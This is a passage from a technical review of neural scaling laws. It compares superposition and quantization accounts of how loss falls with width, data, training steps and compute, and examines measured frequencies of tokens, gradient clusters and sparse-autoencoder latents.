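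Some inputs contain many more features than others. In another set of experiments, this variation increased while the average number of active features stayed at 20. Both the critical width and the loss at widths above it rose, since inputs with many active features produce more interference. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, because if all features always occurred together, a single direction would be enough to record whether they were present.

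### Does the loss grow linearly or quadratically with E?

Above the critical width, the formula for the loss is

L ≈ (2/3) · (E²/m) · ln(n/E)

Below the threshold width, the loss is roughly (4/3)E, so with 10,000 features, raising E from 50 to 100 should double the loss of a very narrow network. The same change should multiply the loss of a wide network by about 3.5. The networks trained by Guo and colleagues followed both patterns, and the analysis by Cowsik and colleagues also finds that the loss grows nearly quadratically with E at large widths.

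Liu and colleagues, however, had found that the loss was roughly proportional to E. They used 1,000 features with frequencies proportional to 1/i, and nine values of E from 1 to about 7.5. At a width of 63, the formula above predicts that the loss increases 40-fold over this range, while a proportional loss would increase 7.5-fold, and this difference is too large to be noise.

The small values of E probably explain part of the discrepancy with the theory, which assumes that many features are active and their interference adds up. When an input has just one active feature, nothing interferes with it, and the only error comes from the bias. The loss is then proportional to how often a feature is present, so it should grow closer to linearly with E near E = 1.

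The uneven frequencies may explain more. The ten most common features account for 39% of all activity in these data, and at the largest E the most common one is present in every input. A network can give a few such features plenty of room, so they cause less interference than the formula assumes. Positive weight decay also matters, because it makes the network drop features even where storing them would lower the loss, and dropped features always contribute in proportion to E. This cannot apply to the networks with negative weight decay, which stored every feature.

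The quadratic law therefore has better support for equally common features when many are active at once, and the linear law describes a small set of Zipf-like features. Liu and colleagues concluded that E changes the height of the loss curve but not its exponent. According to the newer theory, this holds only while every network is wider than the critical width. A larger E raises the critical width, and the narrowest networks then fall below it, where the curve is flatter.

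### The link to compressed sensing

The expression E ln(n/E) also appears in *compressed sensing*, the theory of reconstructing a sparse signal from a small number of measurements. If at most k numbers in a list of n are nonzero, on the order of k ln(n/k) random linear measurements are enough to recover the whole list exactly. The logarithm reflects the information needed to specify which k entries are nonzero, since the log of the number of possible choices is about k ln(n/k) + k. In the toy model, the m hidden numbers are the measurements and the active features are the nonzero entries.

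The difference comes from how the two methods read the signal back. Compressed sensing solves an optimization problem for each input, searching for a sparse list that agrees with all the measurements. The toy network multiplies by a matrix once and applies a ReLU. Each output then depends only on its own noisy reading, which is why Cowsik and colleagues found that replacing the ReLU with any other function would not help much. Compressed sensing can therefore reach zero error above its threshold, while the network's error only declines as 1/m. Shi and colleagues note that, to read back every combination of active features, a single linear map needs a width almost quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimization needs a nearly linear width.

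Ivanitskiy and colleagues got a result between these extremes by requiring the network only to identify which features are active. Their bound of order √m active features, from the previous section, holds for every possible combination. If the active features are random and a small chance of error is acceptable, the number rises to order m/ln n. This has almost the same form as the critical width, although the critical width concerns what is worth storing and this result concerns what a fixed set of vectors can convey.

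The constants are very different, however. For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of identifying all of them correctly only at a width of nearly 7,000, even if the overlaps are as small as the Welch bound allows. The toy networks stored every feature at a width of 350. Much of the gap arises because the theorem requires all 10,000 outputs to be right at once, while the squared error tolerates many small mistakes. The theorem also gives only a sufficient width, so the true requirement may be much lower.

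### A test with distilled language models

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, applied critical width to language models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Students often stop improving at some loss above zero, and Sarkar and Deka propose that this happens because they are too narrow to store all of the teacher's features. In their theory, a student of width m can store m / (p ln(1/p)) features, the same number as in the formula for r above. It keeps the most important ones, and its loss is the total importance of the rest. Stored features cause no loss in this theory, unlike in the toy networks, so the predicted loss reaches zero at the critical width.

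The teacher was Pythia-410M, with a width of 1,024. To estimate n and E, Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents on three of its layers. In the middle layer, about 28,700 latents were in use and 218 were active at a time, which gives a critical width of 1,065. The other two layers gave 1,147 and 1,186. These estimates depend strongly on the autoencoder. For one layer, the paper's text reports about 7,400 active latents during training, but a table reports 235. The larger number would raise the critical width to more than 10,000.

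They then trained five students with the teacher's depth and widths from 128 to 1,024.

| Student width | Predicted loss, in units of feature importance | Measured loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

Wider students did better, but almost any theory would predict that. All five widths are below the critical width, so the experiment could not show whether anything changes at that width. The losses also do not follow the 1/m law, under which each doubling of the width would reduce the loss by half as much as the previous doubling. The measured reductions were 0.31, 0.28 and 0.15.

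Sarkar and Deka multiplied the predictions by 8.97 and added a constant of 0.623 to match them to the measurements, which gave an R² of 0.993. They interpret the constant as an architectural limit that does not depend on width. But the widest student has the same architecture as its teacher and could in principle copy it exactly, so its loss of 0.586 more likely reflects incomplete training. The paper's second fit, a power law of width, has an R² of 0.998 and a constant of only 0.13. Width explains less than 1% of the widest student's loss under the first fit and about three quarters under the second.

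The theory implies that the narrowest student lost 88% of the teacher's features. Yet simple classifiers could detect whether a text was in French, contained code or dealt with sports almost as accurately from the student's internal activity as from the teacher's. Accuracy changed by an average of only 1.3 percentage points across six such concepts. Sarkar and Deka suggest that many fine-grained features support each broad concept, so a student can lose most of them and still recognise the concept. They did not check whether individual features had disappeared, so the results are equally compatible with a student that drops most features and one that stores them all with more interference.

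## What changes when training time or data is the limit?

The derivations so far cover what a network of a given size can hold, and assume that training finds the best arrangement. Real training runs have a limited amount of text and a limited number of steps. If data or steps run out first, the network learns fewer skills than it has room for, and its loss falls with a different exponent. In the quantization model, the excess loss still falls as K^(−(a−1)), where K is the number of skills learned, so we only need to know how K grows with each resource.

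### From skills to data, steps and compute

Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill only if its training set contains at least τ examples that use it. In a set of D examples, about D · p_k use skill k, so the rarest skill the network can learn satisfies

D · p_K = τ

Since p_k is proportional to k^(−a), this gives K ∝ (D/τ)^(1/a), and therefore

L(D) − L_∞ ∝ D^(−(a−1)/a)

The data exponent is α_D = (a−1)/a. Hutter had found the same exponent for a learner that needs to see each feature only once. Raising the threshold from one example to many keeps the exponent the same but makes the curve less noisy, because a single rare example no longer determines whether the network learns a skill.

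When training uses fresh examples at every step, the speed of gradient descent may be the limit instead. A skill that matters for a fraction p_k of the examples contributes a gradient roughly proportional to p_k, so Michaud and colleagues assume that learning it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. Skill K then takes about K^a steps, so S steps are enough to learn K ∝ S^(1/a) skills, and the step exponent α_S is also (a−1)/a.

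Compute is roughly parameters times steps if every step processes the same number of examples. A network that learns K skills needs parameters in proportion to K and about K^a steps, so its compute grows as K^(a+1). The loss then falls with compute C as C^(−(a−1)/(a+1)).

| Limiting resource | Skills learned | Exponent | a = 1.4 | a = 1.083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | ∝ N | a − 1 | 0.40 | 0.083 |
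| Data D or steps S | ∝ D^(1/a) or S^(1/a) | (a−1)/a | 0.29 | 0.077 |
| Compute C | ∝ C^(1/(a+1)) | (a−1)/(a+1) | 0.17 | 0.040 |

Loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters because most new examples repeat what the network already knows. With a = 1.4, a network that has learned the thousand most common skills learns nothing from 95% of new examples. Learning ten times as many skills takes ten times the parameters, 25 times the data and 250 times the compute, and reduces the excess loss by a factor of only 2.5.

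For a given amount of compute, neither parameters nor steps should be in excess, so the best number of steps grows as N^a. If a is close to 1, data and parameters should grow almost in proportion, roughly as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for language models.

The model also links two measurable exponents, since α_D should equal α_N/(1 + α_N). Michaud and colleagues compared this with exponents from many earlier studies and judged the data too messy to support or contradict it. The language-model fits from the first section allow a narrower check:

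| Fit | α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues, own grid | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The measured exponent is higher than predicted in every row. But on the training curves of the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured step exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, lower than the 0.077 predicted from the parameter exponent of 0.083. These curves are a weak test because they include the irreducible loss, which flattens them.

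### Convergence times in the parity experiment

Multitask sparse parity, the artificial task with 500 subtasks of known frequency, gives a cleaner test. With a = 1.4, theory predicts a step exponent of 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. They traced the difference to the assumption that the time to learn a subtask scales as p^(−1), where p is the subtask's frequency. The measured time scaled as p^(−0.81), so the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected.

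This explains only part of the gap. If subtask K takes K^(0.81a) steps to learn, the exponent becomes (a−1)/(0.81a), which is 0.35 for a = 1.4. The rest probably comes from the cutoff at rank 500, which steepens this curve as well as the one for parameters. Once a network has learned the ten most common subtasks, the local exponent in K is 0.51 rather than 0.4, and dividing that by 0.81a gives 0.45.

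The data exponent was also too high when a was small, for a different reason. Michaud and colleagues trained on a fixed set of examples for many passes and recorded the loss when it was lowest on unseen examples. The network had not yet learned some subtasks by then. When they also counted the subtasks learned later, the total grew approximately as D^(1/a), as the threshold argument predicts. They attribute the early minimum to the lack of regularization (measures against overfitting).

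### An exactly solvable version

Nam and colleagues (2024) solved a version of this problem exactly. In their model each skill has a strength r_k, which is the product of two trainable numbers. The strength starts near 0 and should reach 1. For a squared error weighted by frequency, continuous gradient descent gives

dr_k/dt = 2 p_k r_k (1 − r_k)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because each of the two numbers grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other, and both start small. With a starting strength of 0.001, the skill reaches 10% of its full strength at time 2.35/p_k, half at 3.45/p_k and 90% at 4.55/p_k. Each skill therefore appears fairly suddenly after a long plateau, although its strength grows continuously. With one fitted parameter, the calculated curves matched those of small networks trained on multitask sparse parity.

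The power law does not depend on the S shape. Suppose only that the error on skill k depends on time through the product p_k t, so that it is some function f(p_k t). With p_k = k^(−a), the total loss is

L(t) = Σ k^(−a) f(k^(−a) t)

Replacing the sum by an integral and substituting k = t^(1/a) x gives

L(t) ≈ t^(−(a−1)/a) · ∫ x^(−a) f(x^(−a)) dx

The integral is a constant, so any f for which it is finite gives the exponent (a−1)/a. Skills may appear suddenly or improve gradually, as long as a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. The time exponent is therefore weak evidence about whether skills are discrete. Measuring it tests the relation between frequency and learning time, which can fail, as the parity experiment shows.

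### Skills that fall like dominoes

The choice of optimizer is one reason for the failure. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. They used Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales the update of each weight. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rare task as the common one. Its performance on the rare task began to improve quickly once it had finished learning the common task, a pattern they call the *domino effect*.

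They explain it with SignGD, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. While the network is still learning the common skill, that skill's gradient is larger and determines almost all the signs. Once the skill is learned, its gradient vanishes and the rare skill determines the signs. The rare skill's gradient may be tiny, but the steps are as large as before. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it learns a rare skill slowly throughout.

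Liu and colleagues compared the optimizers in a simplified model in which each skill corresponds to one direction in a space of 1,000 weights. With plain gradient descent, the ratio of two skills' learning times grew in proportion to the ratio of their frequencies. With SignGD, it levelled off at 2. With Adam, it grew more slowly than the ratio of the frequencies. Michaud and colleagues used Adam in the parity experiment, so Adam is a plausible source of the p^(−0.81) scaling.

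To describe many skills at once, Liu and colleagues treat learning as competition for a fixed pool of resources. Let u_k be the part of skill k that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1. Then

du_k/dt = −η p_k u_k / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N_0)

The numerator measures how strongly skill k pulls on the weights, and the sum in the denominator is the total pull of all skills. The constant N_0 represents wasted resources. It grows when gradients are noisier or batches are smaller and shrinks when the learning rate is lower, but in the paper's simulations it did not depend on the frequencies of the skills.

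The equations have an exact solution. All skills follow u_k = C^(p_k), where C falls from 1 towards 0, and C reaches a given value at time

t = [Σ_j (1 − C^(p_j)) − N_0 ln C] / η

From this we can work out when the network learns a skill of given rank. Let "learned" mean that u_k has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%, which happens when ln C = −1/p_k. For a long list of skills with a above 1, the time is then

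t_k ≈ [Γ(1 − 1/a) · k + N_0 · ζ(a) · k^a] / η

where Γ, the gamma function, gives a constant of about 3.15 for a = 1.4. The first term comes from competition between skills and grows in proportion to the rank. The second comes from waste and grows as 1/p_k, as in the original derivation.

When the first term dominates, the network learns skills at a steady rate, so K is proportional to S and the step exponent is a − 1, the same as for parameters. Later the second term dominates, and the exponent falls to (a−1)/a. For a = 1.4 and N_0 = 0.1, the two terms are equal at about rank 330. The exponent measured in a run may thus depend on the optimizer settings and the length of the run, even if the skill frequencies are the same.

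In the domino model, the simplest description Liu and colleagues give, skills are learned one after another in strict sequence. They intend it for tasks with a strong hierarchy, where later skills build on earlier ones. If every skill takes the same time to learn, the step exponent is a − 1 throughout, and the compute exponent rises from (a−1)/(a+1) to (a−1)/2. With a = 1.4, the step exponent is 0.40 and the compute exponent rises to 0.20.

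In three of the five language-model fits above (one by Hoffmann and colleagues and two by Videau and colleagues), the measured data exponent lies between (a−1)/a and a − 1, with a taken from the parameter exponent. This range would be expected if rare skills took longer to learn than common ones, but less than in proportion to their rarity. The other two fits have data exponents above a − 1, although for Besiroglu and colleagues the excess is within the standard error.

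### A joint law for model size and unique data

So far each resource has been the only limit. In practice a network has both limited size and limited data, and the Chinchilla formula handles this by adding one term for each. The quantization model implies a different combination. The number of skills a network can learn is at most about

K = min(γ_N · N, γ_U · U^(1/a))

where U is the number of unique training tokens and the two γ's are constants. Repeated passes over the same text do not count, because they add no new rare skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* replaces the sharp minimum with a smooth version, in which 1/K is a sum of two terms. With A and B as fitted constants, the loss is then

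L(N, U) = L_∞ + (A/N + B/U^(1/a))^(a−1)

This formula has the right limits. With unlimited data the excess loss falls as N^(−(a−1)), and with an unlimited network as U^(−(a−1)/a). The derivation fixes only these limits, and the smooth transition between them is a convenience. A second version, called SoftQ, therefore adds a parameter ρ for how sharp the transition is:

L(N, U) = L_∞ + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/a))^((a−1)/ρ)

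In the original model, parameters and data limit the number of skills independently, so more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. The smooth form also lessens this weakness, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledged.

In the additive formula, going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. In the joint formulas, the loss falls less for small models because they lack room for the rare skills in the extra text.

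The researchers tested this on 20 combinations of five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of unique text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. They tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay for each combination, so the results approximate the lowest loss that the data and model size allow. The gain from more data did increase with model size. According to the fitted SoftQ formula, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest, while the fitted Chinchilla formula gives 0.35 for both.

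The table lists the typical errors (root mean square, in nats) of four formulas. For one column, the researchers fitted the formulas to the three smaller data budgets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. Another column uses a separate set of runs by Kim and colleagues. The formula by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) modifies Chinchilla by letting the value of repeated data and excess parameters level off.

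| Formula | Fitted parameters | All 20 runs | Predicting 400M tokens | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quantization, simple | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Quantization, SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The simple quantization formula has fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula and about half the error, which is good evidence that model size and data limit a shared quantity. This result does not show that the quantity is a number of discrete skills, since any theory with a shared bottleneck would predict that extra data helps larger models more.

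The fitted constants give much weaker support. When the simple formula is fitted to all 20 runs, a is 1.14 and the irreducible loss is 0.23 nats. Without the runs at 400 million tokens, a is 1.13 and the irreducible loss is nearly zero. On the runs by Kim and colleagues, a is 1.50 and the irreducible loss is 2.32. SoftQ is similarly unstable, with values of ρ between 0.8 and 1.4. As in the fits in the first section, a higher irreducible loss goes with a larger exponent. The formula predicts losses well, but it does not measure how steeply the frequencies of skills fall.

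### Training with a bottleneck

The superposition account makes a different prediction for width, and may also do so for time. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a small "student" network trained to imitate a fixed "teacher". The input has 1,024 sparse features with values between 0 and 1, and feature i occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−a). The teacher multiplies feature i by i^(−b), so b sets how quickly the importance of a feature's output channel declines with rank. The student trains by plain gradient descent on squared error, with fresh data at every step.

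Without superposition, the student has one dimension per feature and learns each multiplier separately. Its error on feature i starts at i^(−b) and shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. The loss is then, up to a constant,

L(t) ∝ Σ i^(−(a+2b)) exp(−(2/3) t i^(−a))

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The exponent of the first factor contains 2b because squared error squares the multiplier. By time t the student has learned the features up to about rank t^(1/a), and the rest contribute a tail that falls as

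L(t) ∝ (t^(1/a))^(−(a+2b−1)) = t^(−(a+2b−1)/a)

For b = 0 the exponent is (a−1)/a, as in the quantization model. A larger b makes the loss fall faster, because the features still to be learned matter less. With a = 1.4, raising b from 0 to 0.5 raises the exponent from 0.29 to 1. The measured exponents agreed closely with the formula. Chen and colleagues also calculated that the exponent is close to 1 if frequencies fall exponentially with rank and 2 if they fall linearly to zero.

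The student with superposition has a narrower hidden space, with 128 to 512 dimensions in the main comparison. A fixed random matrix W compresses the input, and a trainable square matrix B processes the compressed vector. The transpose of W then expands the result, followed by a trainable bias and a ReLU. In the middle of training, the loss fell with an exponent of about 1 for every tested width, values of a from 0.5 to 2, and b up to 0.5. Without superposition, the exponent would be only 0.09 for a = 1.1 and b = 0.

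The reason appears to be that the bottleneck mixes the features. Every entry of B receives gradients from common and rare features together, so the student cannot learn them one at a time. At time 1,000, the student without a bottleneck had learned about 400 features and hardly anything about the others. With the bottleneck, the errors on all features were of similar size and fell together. The case b = 0 shows why common features can help rare ones. The teacher copies its input, and a multiple of the identity matrix in place of B copies every feature approximately, including those that have not yet occurred. The quantization model excludes this kind of transfer because it assumes that practising one skill does not improve another.

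Chen and colleagues could not derive the exponent of 1, though their calculations for a version without the bias and ReLU explain why features improve at similar rates. The two students also differ in more than width, since only the one with the bottleneck has a bias and a ReLU.

The exponent of 1 also depends on a fitted constant. A narrow student cannot copy 1,024 features exactly, so its loss levels off above zero. Chen and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant floor, and the height of the floor affects the exponent, as it does for language models. However, the measured loss in the middle of training, which does not depend on any fit, was lower with a 512-dimension bottleneck than without one. This advantage is temporary because the student without a bottleneck eventually reaches zero loss.

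They also looked for the best width at each amount of compute, defined as time multiplied by the square of the width. For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the best width grew roughly as compute to the power 0.27, so the number of trainable weights grew roughly as compute to the power 0.54. In the quantization model, the latter power would be 1/(a+1), or 0.48. The two accounts therefore imply a similar split of compute between size and steps in this case, although they differ on how quickly the loss falls with time.

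### Softmax outputs and the one-third law

The time laws above concern squared error, except those for parity tasks and language models. A language model's loss instead depends on probabilities, which a softmax function computes from one number per token, called a *logit*. In February 2026, researchers proposed that when such a model learns sharply peaked distributions, its loss falls as t^(−1/3), regardless of the feature frequencies.

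A small example shows how one third can arise. Suppose that the input x is a random number between −1 and 1, the correct answer is "positive" or "negative", and the network has a single weight w. The difference between its two logits is w·x. The larger w is, the more confident the answers are, but inputs close to zero remain uncertain. The average loss is

L(w) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ln(1 + e^(−wx)) dx ≈ c/w, with c = π²/12

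since only inputs within about 1/w of zero still have a substantial loss. Gradient descent increases w at the rate

dw/dt = c/w²

which gives w = (3ct)^(1/3), so the loss falls as t^(−1/3). Halving it takes eight times as long. A larger w leaves fewer uncertain inputs, and those that remain exert a weaker pull, because they are closer to zero.

This power law arises within a single skill. The softmax has no finite target, because a probability of exactly 1 would require an infinite logit. By contrast, under squared error, the student model of Chen and colleagues approaches a finite target exponentially fast once it begins to learn a feature, so without a bottleneck, a power law requires many features of unequal frequency. The difference between the two laws therefore depends more on the loss function than on whether features overlap.

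The exponent of one third requires plain gradient descent and a continuum of inputs that reaches the boundary between the two answers. If all inputs in the example were at x = 1 or x = −1, the loss would be about e^(−w), gradient descent would increase w at a rate of about e^(−w), and the loss would fall as 1/t. SignGD would increase w at a constant rate, so the loss would fall as 1/t even with the continuum. Language models are usually trained with variants of Adam, so the example does not carry over to them directly.

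The laws also differ in what the network can change. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the feature directions stay random throughout training. Language models learn these directions, and could give common features more room, as the trained toy models in earlier sections did. That might partly restore the order of learning, from common features to rare ones.

If several of these mechanisms operate at once, the loss is roughly the sum of their contributions, and the slowest eventually dominates. Sequential learning with b = 0 has a time exponent of (a−1)/a, so it is slower than the one-third law when a is below 1.5. According to the quantization model, the parameter exponents of language models imply an a between about 1.07 and 1.35, so sequential learning under plain gradient descent should give a time exponent of at most 0.26. A reliable measurement of one third in language models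 would therefore be evidence against sequential learning at that rate, but would be consistent with either the softmax law or a domino-like sequence with a near 1.33.

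## Do real features and skills have the frequencies the models assume?

The quantization model matches the scaling of language models only if skill frequencies follow a power law with an exponent a between about 1.07 and 1.35. The 1/m law of the overlap account holds for a wider range of frequencies. To check the quantization model's requirement, researchers have to count how often features or skills occur in real text, and the result depends on what they count. So far they have counted tokens, groups of similar predictions, and the latents of sparse autoencoders.

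### Tokens

Tokens are the easiest to count because a tokenizer lists them all. Liu and colleagues applied the tokenizers of four model families (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5) to four text collections (Wikipedia articles, web pages, books and the Pile, a mixed collection). For each of the 16 combinations, they counted a million tokens, ranked the token types by frequency, and fitted a straight line to frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. They used 1,000 points evenly spaced in log rank so that the thousands of rare tokens would not dominate the fit. The exponent was close to 1 for all 16 combinations.

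This is Zipf's law, and it is an awkward result for theories in which networks learn features in order of frequency. Suppose that a network stores the K most common of n tokens and drops the rest. At a = 1 its loss is proportional to

Σ_(i>K) 1/i ≈ ln(n/K)

which is a logarithm instead of a power law. Every doubling of K lowers the loss by the same amount, until nothing is left. The table shows this for n = 50,257, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

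| Tokens stored, K | Share of occurrences missed | Local exponent, 1/ln(n/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The local exponent keeps changing as K grows, and it also depends on the total number of features. With a million features instead of 50,257, it would be 0.14 at K = 1,000.

The fit to Pythia needs a = 1.083, and a measurement of "close to 1" cannot rule that out. Over the whole GPT-2 vocabulary, raising a from 1 to 1.083 changes the frequency of the rarest token, relative to the most common one, by a factor of only 2.5. A sample of a million tokens is too small to detect this difference among rare tokens, because under Zipf's law the token at rank 10,000 would appear about nine times and the rarest token about twice.

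Tokens are also a poor stand-in for skills. A network can easily learn that the word "to" exists, but learning when it comes next is much harder. Pairs of successive tokens are slightly closer to skills, since knowing a pair helps to predict its second token. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports counts of both in a collection of educational web text. Single-token frequencies followed Zipf's law as usual, while the frequencies of the roughly 130 million distinct pairs followed a broken power law, whose slope changes partway down the frequency ranking.

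### Groups of similar predictions

Nobody has a list of the skills that a language model uses, so Michaud and colleagues tried to discover one by grouping tokens whose loss gradients point in similar directions. The gradient for a token measures how the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each weight, so two predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients.

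The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters. They chose 10,000 tokens on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, so it gave the right token a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these are very common and were hard to group in early tests. They then scaled every gradient to length 1, computed the angle between each pair, and clustered the gradients by these angles using spectral clustering, an algorithm that finds groups of mutually similar items. Many of the clusters made sense. One contained continuations of number sequences, and most of the others contained predictions of a single token for a consistent reason.

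"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimates how often the model uses a skill from the size of the corresponding cluster. The clustering algorithm needs the number of clusters in advance, and there was no obvious choice, so the researchers tried many and fitted a line to the upper edge of the resulting curves of cluster size against rank. Between ranks 100 and 1,000 the slope was −1.24, compared with the −1.08 predicted from the Pythia exponent of 0.083. They estimated the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the two slopes were roughly compatible.

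The uncertainty in the measured slope allows values of a from 1.04 to 1.44, which correspond to parameter exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both the fits without a loss floor (about 0.08) and those with one (about 0.35). The predicted slope also depends on whether the fit includes a floor. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refits the same Pythia losses with a floor, the exponent nearly doubles and the squared error of the fit falls almost tenfold. The predicted slope would then be about −1.15, closer to the measured one.

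Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where the subtask frequencies were known to have a slope of −1.4. They clustered the gradients of 10,000 examples. Gradients from the same subtask were more alike on average than gradients from different subtasks, but the clusters gave a slope of only about −1.1. There is no good reason to assume that the method has the same bias on language, but if it did, the true slope there would be about −1.5, which is steeper than the quantization model needs. In a simulation with random vectors in place of gradients, the estimated slopes rose with the true ones but differed from them by around 0.2. The stated uncertainty comes from this simulation.

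The sample is also too small for the range of the fit. Suppose the theory's frequencies are right, with a = 1.083, and the small model has learned the thousand most common skills. Among 10,000 tokens that depend on these skills, about 12 would use the skill of rank 100 and about one the skill of rank 1,000. No clustering method can recover a group with one member, so the lower half of the fitted range must consist largely of artefacts.

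The choice of tokens also limits the test. A token that a 19-million-parameter model predicts with 90% confidence depends on skills that even a very small model has, but the loss curves of larger models depend on the frequencies of the skills that small models lack.

### Autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders give far larger samples. If each latent matched a real feature, the fraction of tokens on which it fires would be that feature's p_i in the theory.

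*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) fitted a shifted Zipf curve to the firing frequencies of latents in autoencoders publicly released by Gao and colleagues. Under this curve, the frequency of the i-th most common latent is proportional to 1/(i + β)^a. For activations the size of GPT-2's, the best values were a ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8. The shift flattens the curve for the few most common latents and hardly matters beyond rank 100. The curve explained 98.2% of the variation overall and 99.6% between ranks 100 and 20,000. Beyond rank 20,000, latents fired much less often than the curve predicts.

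Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often latents fired on 100,000 unseen tokens in three autoencoders with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. In the middle of the range, the frequencies roughly followed power laws with exponents from 1.00 to 1.20, and the fits explained 87 to 89% of the variation. In the tail, the frequencies again dropped sharply. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found much shallower slopes in two Gemma Scope autoencoders.

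| Items counted | Ranks fitted | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (Liu and colleagues) | Whole vocabulary | Close to 1 |
| Gradient clusters (Michaud and colleagues) | 100–1,000 | 1.24, ± at least 0.2 |
| Latents, GPT-2 size (Ayonrinde) | Best fit at 100–20,000 | About 1.0, with a shift |
| Latents, three sizes (Peter and Søgaard) | Middle of the range | 1.00–1.20 |
| Latents, Gemma Scope, 16,000 | 100–10,000 | 0.74 |
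| Latents, Gemma Scope, 32,000 | 100–10,000 | 0.57 |

The slopes in the table span a wider range than the theory allows, and when *a* is below 1, the frequency-ordered account gives no power law. However, the slopes may not be properties of the text, because the autoencoder affects the shape of the curve.

Firing frequencies depend on the autoencoder's settings, most clearly in the average. Peter and Søgaard's autoencoders keep only the k strongest latents for each token, so the average firing frequency is k divided by the number of latents, whatever the text contains. They chose k = 64, 128 and 256 for the three sizes, which gives 0.39% each time. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports clear trends in firing frequencies on embeddings of research abstracts as k and the number of latents change.

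The slope also changes with dictionary size. It was shallower for the larger of the two Gemma Scope autoencoders, and Peter and Søgaard saw slightly shallower slopes at larger sizes too. If latents corresponded to real features, a larger dictionary would add rare features at the end of the list and leave the first 10,000 ranks roughly unchanged.

Training probably distorts the tail. Ayonrinde suggests that a latent that rarely fires gets few updates, which makes it less useful, so it fires even less. Ayonrinde therefore adds a training term that strengthens latents firing far below the Zipf curve. One of the paper's new designs gives each latent a quota of tokens that follows the curve with a = 1, though the same design could give every latent an equal quota. In such an autoencoder, the researcher chooses the frequency curve, so measuring it reveals nothing about the text.

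Michaud, Gorton and McGrath list other possible distortions. Latents may stand for combinations of features, or a specific latent may take over some of the occurrences of a general one, or many latents may divide up one feature manifold. The effect of the last of these can be worked out in a simple case. Let the feature of rank i receive a number of latents proportional to i^(−s), with s below 1, and let each latent fire on an equal share of the feature's occurrences. The firing frequencies of the latents then follow a power law with exponent

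(a − s) / (1 − s)

With s = 0.5, features with a = 1.2 produce latents with a slope of 1.4, features with a = 0.8 produce a slope of 0.6, and features with a = 1 produce a slope of 1. Dividing up manifolds in this way raises exponents above 1 and lowers exponents below 1. If the true exponent is above 1, some other distortion would have to explain Gemma Scope's values of 0.57 and 0.74.

Researchers can rely less on how often latents fire by counting how often known concepts occur in text and recording the dictionary size at which a latent for each concept first appears. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath recount that researchers at Anthropic found that autoencoders learned concepts approximately in order of frequency, and that these frequencies were roughly Zipfian. If a dictionary of N latents contains the N most common concepts, its rarest concept has a frequency proportional to N^(−a). Doubling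 the dictionary would then reach concepts half as common if a = 1, and 0.41 times as common if a = 1.3. Manifolds that absorb many latents would still distort this comparison.

Two recent papers assume a power law, so they are not independent evidence about the frequencies of features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generates artificial data for testing autoencoders, uses Zipf-like firing frequencies by default and cites Ayonrinde and the quantization paper as grounds. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted neurons that respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. In language models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of these shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Their explanation assumes that the importance of features follows a power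 law with an exponent above 1, which keeps the total importance finite, and they cite the quantization model among their reasons.

### What a fitted slope can show

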